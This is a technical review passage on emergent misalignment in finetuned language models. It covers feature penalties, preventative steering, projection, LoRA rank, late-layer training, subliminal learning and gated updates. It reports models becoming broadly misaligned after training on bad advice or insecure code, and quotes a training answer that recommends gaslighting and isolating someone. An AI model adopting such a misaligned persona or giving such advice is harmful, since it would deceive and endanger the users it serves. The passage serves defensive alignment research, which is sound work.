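A penalty is gentler than a projection because it leaves the original model's level of the trait in place and only discourages increases. Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors*, also tried penalising movement along a trait direction. This worked less well than they had hoped, and they suspected that the model had begun to represent the trait along other directions during training.

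Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had much more success by penalising 20 features rather than one direction. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and a sparse autoencoder for its 20th layer with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. To choose among them, they first finetuned the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then selected features in three steps:

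1. They compared the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
2. They tested whether adding a feature's direction to the original model produced misalignment, and whether moving the misaligned model the opposite way reduced it. For features whose activity had fallen, they reversed the signs.
3. They measured the effect of the best candidates at the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, and kept the top 20.

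The penalty compares the activity z of each feature with its activity z₀ in the original model on the same token. It adds max(0, z − z₀)² for features that rise with misalignment and max(0, z₀ − z)² for those that fall, so a change in the opposite direction adds no penalty.

In their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for one pass over 5,900 examples. They tested it on 29 prompts about topics such as deception and power-seeking, none of which they had used to choose the features. Two judge models rated the severity of misalignment from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. After training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing all the layers above the 20th gave a better result,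 reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its usual level.

The same 20 features also worked for other training data, including bad legal advice, bad career advice and vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models gave the bad answers they were trained to give only 4.14% less often in relative terms. This is much closer to containment than Nadaf's result, since the models largely kept the trained misbehaviour inside its domain. It also shows that a penalty can suppress a trait elsewhere without destroying a narrow task that is itself an instance of the trait.

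Several controls support the choice of features. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly. Randomly swapping which features the penalty held down and which it held up also weakened the effect. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised features from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13, but penalising only the three features added just before the drop had little effect. The result therefore seems to depend on covering enough of the space, which may be why a penalty on a single direction did worse.

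### The return of misalignment under longer training

The penalty stopped preventing misalignment when training continued. After two passes over the financial data with λ at 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned, and misalignment came back gradually even at high penalty strengths. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned while satisfying the constraint almost perfectly.

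Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer acted on the trait. The trait might have moved to other directions in the first 20 layers. Or the later layers, which the penalty does not reach, might have learned to produce the trait on their own.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found no sign that the features had changed. The sparse autoencoder, which they had not retrained, still reconstructed the model's activations well. They call this a sanity check, and it is weak evidence, because an autoencoder can keep fitting the activations while individual features come to affect behaviour differently.

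Their tests of the later layers were more informative. When they froze every layer above the 20th, misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers were not necessary for its return. They also took a model in which misalignment had returned and, for each token it generated, replaced the residual-stream vector at layer 20 with the original model's vector. Misalignment fell to 0% even though the layers above kept their trained weights, so changes in those layers were not sufficient either. Some signal that caused the misalignment had to pass through layer 20.

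The replacement swapped the whole vector, so it did not show which directions carried the signal. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated their search for features on the model in which misalignment had returned. The 20 best features could still induce and repair misalignment, with an average combined effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. Extending the penalty to a set of 100 features that included new ones kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. These results favour the explanation that Chen and colleagues had only suspected, that the model learns to use other directions in place of the blocked ones.

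The penalty covers only the answers in the finetuning data, so a value near zero shows that the features were barely active while the model processed bad financial advice, but not that they were barely active on the test prompts. A trait could return partly through the original features, on inputs the penalty did not cover. Measuring the same 20 features on the test prompts as misalignment returned would show how much of the effect came from substitute features, and whether the remedy is to penalise more features or to apply the penalty to more varied text.

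The trait's return under longer training also limits what we can conclude from the successful projection experiments. We can't tell from a rate measured after one training run whether the trait is gone or only slower to appear. In the penalty experiments, training for two passes instead of one changed the conclusion.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the trait direction during training. Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the steering vector already supplies the trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training, which should also remove the trait.

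Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training data that contained deliberately malicious answers. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. The researchers added an "evil" vector at layer 20 during three passes over the data and removed it before testing. A judge model then scored the finetuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil.

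The average score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a steering strength of ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A random vector of the same length as the ε = 2 vector left 98% of the trait in place, so the protection did not come simply from disturbing the activations.

Steering also interfered with learning unrelated to the trait. Grant and colleagues made a version of the data in which every answer was in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should allow. Without steering, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. At a steering strength of ε = 2 it wrote 50.8% in capitals, and at strengths of 3 or more the defence blocked most of the habit. Steering strongly enough to block the trait almost completely therefore also suppressed harmless learning from the same data.

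The results varied by trait and model. On the same 7B model, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3-4B, it barely changed the hallucination score, from 99.2 to 98.5, although steering of the same strength lowered the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5. A vector for one trait also did not always protect against a related trait. At a strength of 5, an evil vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, but a sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

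These experiments test whether steering stops a model from acquiring a trait at all. That suits a developer whose data accidentally contains an unwanted trait, but the experiments don't test containment, which would require the trait to survive in one domain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured both how much each method reduced broad misalignment and how much of the trained bad advice survived. Their feature penalty gave a better balance between the two than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to request the bad behaviour explicitly.

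### Why subtracting the direction can strengthen the trait

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a trait direction during training can encourage the trait, as might be expected if adding the direction prevents it. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, updating all its weights, while steering it away from the persona direction. Over three training seeds, the average misalignment rate rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with the stronger of two settings. In the seed for which they reported both settings, the rate was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% with the weaker setting and 51.2% with the stronger one. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, at or below the unsteered rate for each seed.

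This is stronger evidence than the single-seed result for persona-orthogonal finetuning, because the increase was consistent across three seeds and absent in the controls. The direction was also relevant to misalignment from medical advice. In a 32B model already finetuned on the same kind of data, projecting out the model's own persona direction at test time lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%.

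A simplified calculation shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose the loss on the finetuning data is (c − 3)², where c is the trait component that the later layers receive, and the original model produces a component of 0. Ordinary finetuning then trains the earlier layers to produce 3. These layers need to produce only 1 if the developer adds 2 to the component, but 5 if the developer subtracts 2.

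| Operation during training | Later layers receive | Weights learn to produce | Remaining loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Add 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalise with λ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 | 9 |

When the developer switches the operation off, the trait component is whatever the weights have learned to produce. It is 5 after training with subtraction, which is more than ordinary finetuning would have taught. It is 0 after training with projection, because the component never reached the later layers and so training did not change it.

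The last column is relevant to the problem of substitute directions. Adding the trait direction gives the later layers the activations they need to fit the data, so no loss remains in this simplified case. A penalty or projection leaves some loss, which training can reduce by finding another direction with the same effect. This could explain why Chen and colleagues found steering more useful than their penalty, and why misalignment returned under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty only with longer training, which allowed time to find substitutes.

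Grant and colleagues measured the pressure that this explanation assumes. At layer 20, they calculated the cosine between the trait direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. A positive value means that training would strengthen the trait component. On the malicious data, the average was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the evil vector added. Adding a random vector instead did not reverse the pressure along the evil direction. These cosines are small, but for comparison, the average along a random direction without steering was close to zero. After training without steering, the trait component was 5.7 units higher than in the original model, while after training with the evil vector and then removing it, the component was 7.0 units lower than in the original.

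The same pattern appears in the loss. When a developer adds εv to every token, the loss changes with ε at the rate

dL/dε = Σₜ ∇ₕₜL·v

where the sum runs over tokens and ∇ₕₜL is the gradient with respect to the vector hₜ for token t. The loss along this line reaches a minimum where the summed pressure changes sign. For the evil data, the minimum came at about ε = 0.75. Beyond it, the steering vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, so training pushes the component down. On the other side, including where ε is zero, training pushes it up. Subtracting the direction moves the model further to that side, which fits the reversal found by Drake and Eberstadt, though they used different data and a different kind of finetuning.

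The explanation is incomplete, however, because the model still scored 63.3 for evil when steered at ε = 1. That is already past the minimum, so it should have prevented the trait if the trait depended only on this component. Training must have taught much of the trait by other means.

A second set of experiments by Grant and colleagues confirms this. During one pass over the data, they altered the gradient's component along the trait direction at every layer in the backward pass, without changing the activations. Forcing the component to weaken the trait lowered the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5, and forcing it to strengthen the trait raised the score to 96.1, but deleting it left the score at 89.6. On harmless data, forced strengthening produced a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

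The sign of the gradient's component along the trait direction can therefore determine whether a model learns the trait, but removing the component has little effect. Forcing the sign shows what the gradient can do but is not a practical defence. Forced strengthening reduced coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing the component in either direction for more than one pass made the model incoherent. Even in preventative steering, the reversed component accounted for only part of the protection. Deleting it while steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90.0.

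### Forward and backward effects of a projection

Concept ablation finetuning projects a direction out of the activations, which also deletes the gradient along that direction. Deleting the gradient alone did almost nothing, and Nadaf similarly found that projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient left misalignment unchanged. The protection in the projection experiments therefore probably came from removing the trait component in the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions.

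One reason may be that the forward pass also determines what later layers can learn to read. For a weight matrix with input x, the gradient from one token is

G = gxᵀ

where g is the gradient at the matrix's output. If a projection has removed v̂ from x, then Gv̂ = g(xᵀv̂) = 0. A plain gradient step leaves the matrix's response to v̂ unchanged. If the developer deletes only the backward component, x still contains the trait. The step can then make the matrix respond more strongly to a trait component that malicious training text already produces. The argument ignores the normalisation that transformers apply before most matrices read the stream, and it covers only the matrices that read directly from a projected vector. It does at least show that a projection of activations restricts learning in a way that the corresponding deletion in the backward pass does not.

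The evidence for this explanation comes from different settings. Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient for a single direction in a 7B model trained on malicious answers, while Nadaf projected a subspace out of a 14B model trained on bad advice. A direct test would compare three runs on the same data, removing the trait component from only the forward pass, only the backward pass, or both.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the conflict between their own two results differently. They distinguish covert training data, such as insecure code that never mentions a harmful aim, from overt data, such as plainly bad medical advice. They argue that with covert data the persona is a shortcut to lower loss, so blocking it forces the model to learn the narrow task another way. With overt data, they see the persona as part of a solution spread across many directions, so training compensates when the persona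 is suppressed. They conclude that removing a trait direction is useful for covert data but can be harmful for overt data.

But their experiments differed in more than the data. They projected the direction out for insecure code and subtracted it for medical advice, and they also changed the model size and finetuning method. Nadaf's experiment separates some of these factors because it used projection with overtly bad advice, and misalignment fell to zero. The difference between projection and subtraction therefore explains the results at least as well as the difference between covert and overt data.

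The same reasoning applies to a result from Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7B model towards the persona while finetuning it on insecure code and found no more misalignment than with a random vector. They take this as evidence that pushing a model along the direction during training cannot install the trait. But steering towards a trait during training is preventative steering, which should reduce how far finetuning shifts the weights towards the trait. The compensation account therefore predicts no increase, and the 7B model showed little misalignment from insecure code to begin with. Projecting out and subtracting the same direction in one model, on both kinds of data, would distinguish the two explanations.

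## Limiting the rank, size or location of the update

A developer has to find a trait direction before projecting it out or penalising it, but can limit the update's rank, its size, or the layers it changes without finding one. Many developers already finetune with LoRA and weight decay, so if these limits contained trait generalisation, ordinary practice would offer some protection.

### Why a small update can have broad effects

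In a single layer, a small weight update ΔW changes the output only a little on any one input. The update adds ΔWx to the output for input x, and the length of this term is at most ‖ΔW‖‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. But the bound is the same for all inputs of the same length, so it does not confine the change to the finetuning domain. A limit on rank is weaker still, because a rank-1 matrix can be as large as training makes it.

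In a rank-1 update BA, the row A determines which inputs the update affects. Suppose that every prompt gives the layer's input a component of 10 along some shared direction, and that medical prompts add a component of 3 along a second direction. The medical training data call for an output change of 2 units along B. Many choices of A would provide it:

| A (shared part, medical part) | Length of A | Change on medical prompts | Change on other prompts |
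|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0.667) | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.183, 0.055) | 0.19 | 2 | 1.83 |

All three updates have rank 1 and fit the medical data equally well, so a limit on rank cannot separate them. A limit on size favours updates that affect other prompts too. The smallest update that fits the data is in the third row, and 92% of its effect carries over to other prompts, while the narrow update in the first row needs an A about 3.5 times as long. This happens because the shared component is larger than the medical one. Real activations are more complicated, but Soligo and colleagues reached a similar view in a later paper (2026). Drake and Eberstadt cite that paper as describing broad misalignment as the lower-loss solution.

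If the original model already uses the direction of B to represent a reckless speaker, the update only has to amplify that signal for the later layers to produce reckless answers on any subject.

Turner and colleagues, who published the bad-advice datasets, made Qwen2.5-14B broadly misaligned by training a single rank-1 adapter, which has on the order of one trainable parameter for every million parameters in the model. A low rank therefore does not guarantee that a trait stays contained, although a lower rank might still reduce how far it spreads.

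### In-domain and out-of-domain rates on one line

A low out-of-domain rate at low rank could mean the trait spread less, or only that the model learned less. Mukherjee and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing in-domain and out-of-domain rates across many finetuning runs. The five models were Qwen2.5 at 14B and 7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which is not a transformer. For unsafe advice, they trained on medical or extreme-sports questions and tested on five other subjects. For sycophancy, meaning uncritical agreement with the user, they trained on legal or medical questions and tested on four others.

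The researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², which produced models that had learned almost nothing and models that gave unsafe advice nearly every time. On Qwen2.5-14B they also varied the number of examples, the number of passes over them, the batch size and the weight decay. A judge model labelled each answer as showing the trait, not showing it, or degenerate. The researchers dropped any test in which at least a quarter of the answers were degenerate.

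Before comparing the rates, they applied a probit transform to each. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the number z for which a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below z with probability p. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 15.9% becomes −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change, so a rise from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84.1%.

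One way to picture this is that each prompt has a threshold, drawn from a normal distribution, and training supplies a push. The model shows the trait on every prompt whose threshold is below the push, so the probit of the trait's rate gives the size of the push. The probit is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, so Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k is the number of answers that show the trait and n is the total number of answers.

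After the transform, the two rates followed an approximately straight line with intercept a and slope b:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

For each pair of subjects, runs from all five models fell close to a single line, though the line differed between pairs. The line explained 97% of the variance when models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice. Miller and colleagues (2021) had already found the same kind of line in image classification, where accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data.

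A stricter test is to fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. For sycophancy, the median R² was 0.94, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the fifth model's average. For unsafe advice, the median was 0.67, and 7 of the 50 tests scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. Some of the failures came from OLMo-3. When it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medical advice, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The line is therefore a useful approximation across models, but developers should calibrate it for each model.

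Changing the rank barely changed the line relating out-of-domain to in-domain rates. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on medical advice with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 and also with full finetuning, which updates every weight. In each of the five test subjects, the slopes differed by at most 0.13. The slopes also differed by at most 0.13 across six weight-decay settings. On a line with intercept −1 and slope 0.63 on a probit scale, reducing the in-domain rate from 84.1% to 50% reduces the out-of-domain rate from 36% to 16%. If a lower rank or stronger weight decay moves a model along this line, it reduces transfer only by reducing how much the model learns in-domain.

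The evidence on rank is stronger than the evidence on weight decay, because the experiment tested only mild weight decay. AdamW changes a weight w at each step by about −η(m/√s + κw), where κ is the weight decay and the other symbols are as before. At the highest κ tested, 0.1, the decay term κw for a weight of 0.02 is 0.002, while m/√s is close to 1 when successive gradients are similar. In full finetuning, weight decay also pulls each weight towards zero rather than its original value. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary weight decay does not contain the trait, but not what a strong penalty on the update would do.

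### Training only the late layers

Changing which layers could learn did change the slope of the line for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The last three layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training all the layers in all ten pairs of subjects. The median difference was 0.28, more than twice the largest difference they found across ranks.

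The effect of a lower slope depends on how well the model has learned the trait. If both lines have an intercept of −1, which is an illustrative value, the rates are:

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate at slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate at slope 0.37 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15.9% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84.1% | 36% | 26% |
| 97.7% | 60% | 40% |

The two lines cross at an in-domain rate of 50%. The line with the lower slope shows less transfer above that rate and slightly more below it. Even on that line, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time gives unsafe advice outside medicine 40% of the time, so late-layer training can reduce the spread of a trait without containing it.

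Slopes can mislead when intercepts differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared observed rates. They paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three, matching the settings except for the learning rate and requiring in-domain rates within two percentage points of each other. Across the resulting 1,450 comparisons of out-of-domain rates, the late-layer run's rate was lower by a median of only 1.95 points. In the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, it was lower by a median of 28.23 points, and the late-layer run had the lower rate 94.4% of the time.

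These comparisons are not independent, because each pair of runs contributes one comparison per test subject. About three quarters of them come from Qwen2.5-14B. They also compare training late layers with training early layers, while a developer would usually choose between training late layers and training all layers. Early layers are a poor baseline because training only those can cause more transfer than ordinary finetuning. For transfer from medical advice to extreme sports in OLMo-3, the slope was 1.15 when training the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three.

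The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the judge. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescored the medical and do-it-yourself answers with the rubric of Betley and colleagues, the share counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. Training late layers still gave the lower slope. But the highest in-domain rate under this rubric was about 25%, so the rescoring cannot test the result at in-domain rates above 50%, where late-layer training helped most.

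For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Whether a run trained the first or the last three layers, the out-of-domain rate roughly equalled the in-domain rate. A model that was sycophantic about law 84% of the time was about as sycophantic about finance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that other subjects are effectively part of the training domain. Agreeing with the user may also require less knowledge of the subject than giving bad advice about it. A developer therefore cannot assume that late-layer training will reduce the spread of an untested trait.

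Late-layer training probably also limits generalisation that developers want. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested the model on passages from other sources and in other languages. The slope between performance on familiar and unfamiliar passages again fell as they trained later layers. A hospital that trained only a model's last layers might find that its medical skills also carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of question.

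Nobody yet knows why depth matters. One possibility is that a change in the first layers passes through dozens of frozen layers that can convert it into a general trait, while a change in the last three passes through almost none. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a related pattern by adding a trait direction to the original model's activations at different depths. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The slopes were noisy in the early and late layers, where steering produced few unsafe answers, so the test does not rule out this explanation.

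### Low-rank and full finetuning on insecure code

Some researchers suspect that limiting the rank makes unwanted generalisation worse. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) proposed that LoRA has too little freedom to build features for a specific task, so training instead amplifies existing features, including a misaligned persona that would write insecure code. Cundy compared this to method acting. If this is correct, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because the model learns too little at very low ranks and has enough freedom at very high ranks to learn the coding task directly.

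Cundy tested this by finetuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The model predicted unseen examples of insecure code better as the rank rose. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at about rank 50, and then fell, which matched the hypothesis.

But the effect was small. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions, one about the model's wishes and one about making money quickly. Other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at the highest ranks, which Cundy acknowledges should not happen if constrained training were the only cause. Cundy did not have enough memory to run full finetuning for comparison, and had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192. The decline at high ranks therefore partly coincides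 with the change in precision.

Drake and Eberstadt made the missing comparison between rank-32 LoRA and full finetuning on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full finetuning. The rate with full finetuning was no higher than after training on secure code. The difference between the two methods held across four seeds. It also appeared in the base model, which has had no instruction training, where the rates were 1.8% with LoRA and 0.06% with full finetuning.

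Weaker learning doesn't explain the low misalignment rate under full finetuning. The rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% early in training to about 11% at the end, while misalignment never exceeded 0.75%. Drake and Eberstadt also checked whether answers in code were masking the trait. In a fully finetuned Coder model, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of answers in prose from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

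They then varied the rank, with a single run at each. Misalignment was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, so the tightest limit produced the broadest misalignment. Cundy also found that a low rank can make things worse, but Cundy's peak was at a rank of about 50, where Drake and Eberstadt's rates were approaching their minimum. The two experiments used different versions of the model and different prompt formats, and either could have shifted the peak. In the 7B and 14B models, Drake and Eberstadt found rates of about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak.

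Full finetuning offers no general protection either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully finetuned the same 32B model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. Risky financial advice gave 13.9% and extreme-sports advice 6.4%, averaged over the base and instruct models. Drake and Eberstadt did not train the 32B model on medical advice with LoRA, so the two methods have not been compared on this kind of data at that size. The closest comparison is by Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained 14B models on bad medical advice and found similar trends under LoRA and full finetuning. Both papers can be right if rank matters for insecure code in a large enough model but hardly matters for bad advice.

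### Penalties on the size of the update

Full finetuning and LoRA also differ in how far they move the model, so the size of the update might explain the contrast. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with an L2-SP penalty, which adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the list of original weights. Unlike weight decay, it penalises the finetuning update itself. They fully finetuned the 32B model on insecure code at four strengths:

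| λ | Misaligned answers |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% |

Over this range, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0% and the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99%, so the penalty clearly affected training. But it produced broad misalignment far less often than low-rank LoRA did. Misaligned answers rose from 1 in 800 to 9 in 800, which may partly reflect the greater number of answers coherent enough to count. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update, rather than its size, explains why full finetuning on insecure code stays narrow.

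The experiment cannot show that a size penalty contains a trait, because there was no broad misalignment to contain even when λ was 0. It also used only one seed and only insecure code. A test of containment would apply the penalty to bad medical advice, where full finetuning does spread the trait, and compare runs at equal in-domain rates.

### Subliminal learning and rank

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered, is further evidence that low rank can encourage broad changes. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it generate sequences of numbers. A student model finetuned only on those numbers, with all other text removed, often names cats as its favourite animal.

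*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured subliminal learning at different LoRA ranks, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one experiment, the teacher preferred wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared with full finetuning.

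In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) likewise found no effect under full finetuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. They also found that the teacher's instruction shifts its activations by a roughly constant vector, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Resetting the student's activations along this direction to their original value removed more than half of the preference. Nief and colleagues found a matching pattern in the weights, where the largest rank-1 part of the adapter reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64.

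This closely resembles the broad solutions in the example with medical prompts. The model can fit the data narrowly, by learning the teacher's habits with numbers, or broadly, by adding one vector that changes those habits along with much else. A low-rank update has little capacity for the narrow solution but can easily add the vector.

Low rank was not sufficient for the preference to transfer, however. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam but did not transfer the preference. They mention concurrent work that obtained the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result. Full finetuning did not entirely prevent the underlying process either. When the teacher was given an explicit steering vector, added to its activations, instead of an instruction, fully finetuned students could still learn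 the vector, though less strongly and less consistently.

The preference also spread less widely than a trait such as recklessness. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, a student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more reliable effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service updates the weights. The results from open models therefore do not establish that subliminal learning always depends on LoRA.

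### Whether a shortage of capacity explains the results

Drake and Eberstadt attribute their results to both the capacity of the update and the distance between the task and what the misaligned persona normally does. Writing insecure code is far from the persona's normal behaviour, so a model with enough capacity learns it as a separate skill. A low-rank update has too little capacity for that, so the model reuses the persona, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely but also causes broad misalignment. Giving bad medical advice is much closer to the persona, so training on it leads to broad misalignment whatever the method.

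Measurements of activations partly support this account. Drake and Eberstadt calculated the cosine between the trait direction and the average change in activations after training on insecure code. It fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 under full finetuning. Full finetuning on secure code also gave a negative value, so the negative sign seems to be a general effect of full finetuning. Before finetuning, moving the activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, as the account requires, but it also lowered the loss on secure code by about 70% as much. The persona direction must therefore include something useful for writing code in general, and only part of the reduction in loss on insecure code can come from the insecurity.

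Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained broad misalignment by fully finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code, as Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge. The same method and data left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected. If models reused the persona only because the update lacked capacity, an update free to change every weight should have avoided it. The simple version of the account, which Cundy also proposed, therefore fails as a general explanation. Low rank may make persona reuse more likely in some models, but reuse can also occur without it.

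Drake and Eberstadt respond that insecure code may be closer to the misaligned persona in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, in which case full finetuning would lead to broad misalignment by the second route. They present this as a hypothesis, and it could be true, but they cannot measure the distance in GPT-4o. Without an independent measure of distance, the account can fit either outcome, because the task can be called near if full finetuning spreads the trait and far if it doesn't. Even in Qwen2.5, their geometric measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code.

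Drake and Eberstadt instead use a functional measure of how much the finished model's training loss changes as its activations move along the persona direction. Among the fully finetuned 32B models, this slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The misalignment rates follow the same order, but with only four datasets, a measure unrelated to misalignment would produce that order one time in 24. The measure also failed for a 7B model trained on bad medical advice, whose slope was only 0.013 although about 24% of its answers were misaligned. They warn that slopes from models of different sizes are not directly comparable, and suggest that the smaller model became misaligned without using the persona as a shortcut.

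The measurement uses a model that has already finished training, so it cannot yet be used to predict whether the trait will spread. A better test of the account would be to measure the distance of several tasks in a new model before any finetuning, predict which combinations of task and rank will spread the trait, and then train the model to check those predictions.

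## Gates that apply the update only to some inputs

Training only the late layers, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, restricts where in the network the update acts. A gate instead restricts which inputs the update acts on. The update then needs no limit on its size or generality, as long as the gate switches it off outside the narrow domain.

### How a gated update works

With a LoRA update BA, a gated layer computes

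output = W₀x + g(x)BAx

where g(x) lies between 0 and 1. A common choice is

g(x) = σ(w·x + c), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a trainable vector, c is a trainable number, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the gate, the developer collects prompts from the narrow task and reference prompts from outside it, and adds this term to the loss:

−λ(mean of log g(x) over task inputs + mean of log(1 − g(x)) over reference inputs)

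The term is smallest when g is 1 on every task input and 0 on every reference input.

If g is exactly 0 at every token and in every gated layer, the model computes the same thing as the original model, so its answer probabilities don't change. A gate can be closed on any number of reference prompts without restricting BA, as long as it can separate them from task prompts, whereas a null-space constraint restricts the update further with each independent input it protects. Because σ never reaches 0 (at z = −5 it still lets through 0.7% of the update), the developer also has to round small gate values down to 0 to get an exact guarantee.

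The guarantee covers only inputs on which the developer knows the gate is 0. On a new prompt, the gate's value depends on which differences between the two training sets w encodes. If the task prompts are all personal questions about health and the reference prompts all ask for essays, the gate may have learned to recognise personal questions, and would then also open on a personal question about a loan. Because the gate is trained, it can generalise in unintended ways, just as the trait can.

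A gate also removes a training signal that might have kept the update narrow. If δ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, the gradient for B from one token is g(x)δ(Ax)ᵀ, which is zero when the gate is closed. Reference prompts therefore train the gate but not the update, whereas a Kullback–Leibler penalty on an ungated model's answers to the same prompts would change BA itself. With a gate, BA can become the broad solution that makes all advice reckless, and the whole trait can appear whenever the gate opens by mistake.

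Suppose that the original model never shows the trait, and that the model shows it in 40% of answers when the update is on. The gate opens on 2% of ordinary prompts, but on 60% of prompts that resemble the training format:

| Prompts | Gate opens | Answers showing the trait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 2% | 0.02 × 40% = 0.8% |
| Resembling the training format | 60% | 0.60 × 40% = 24% |

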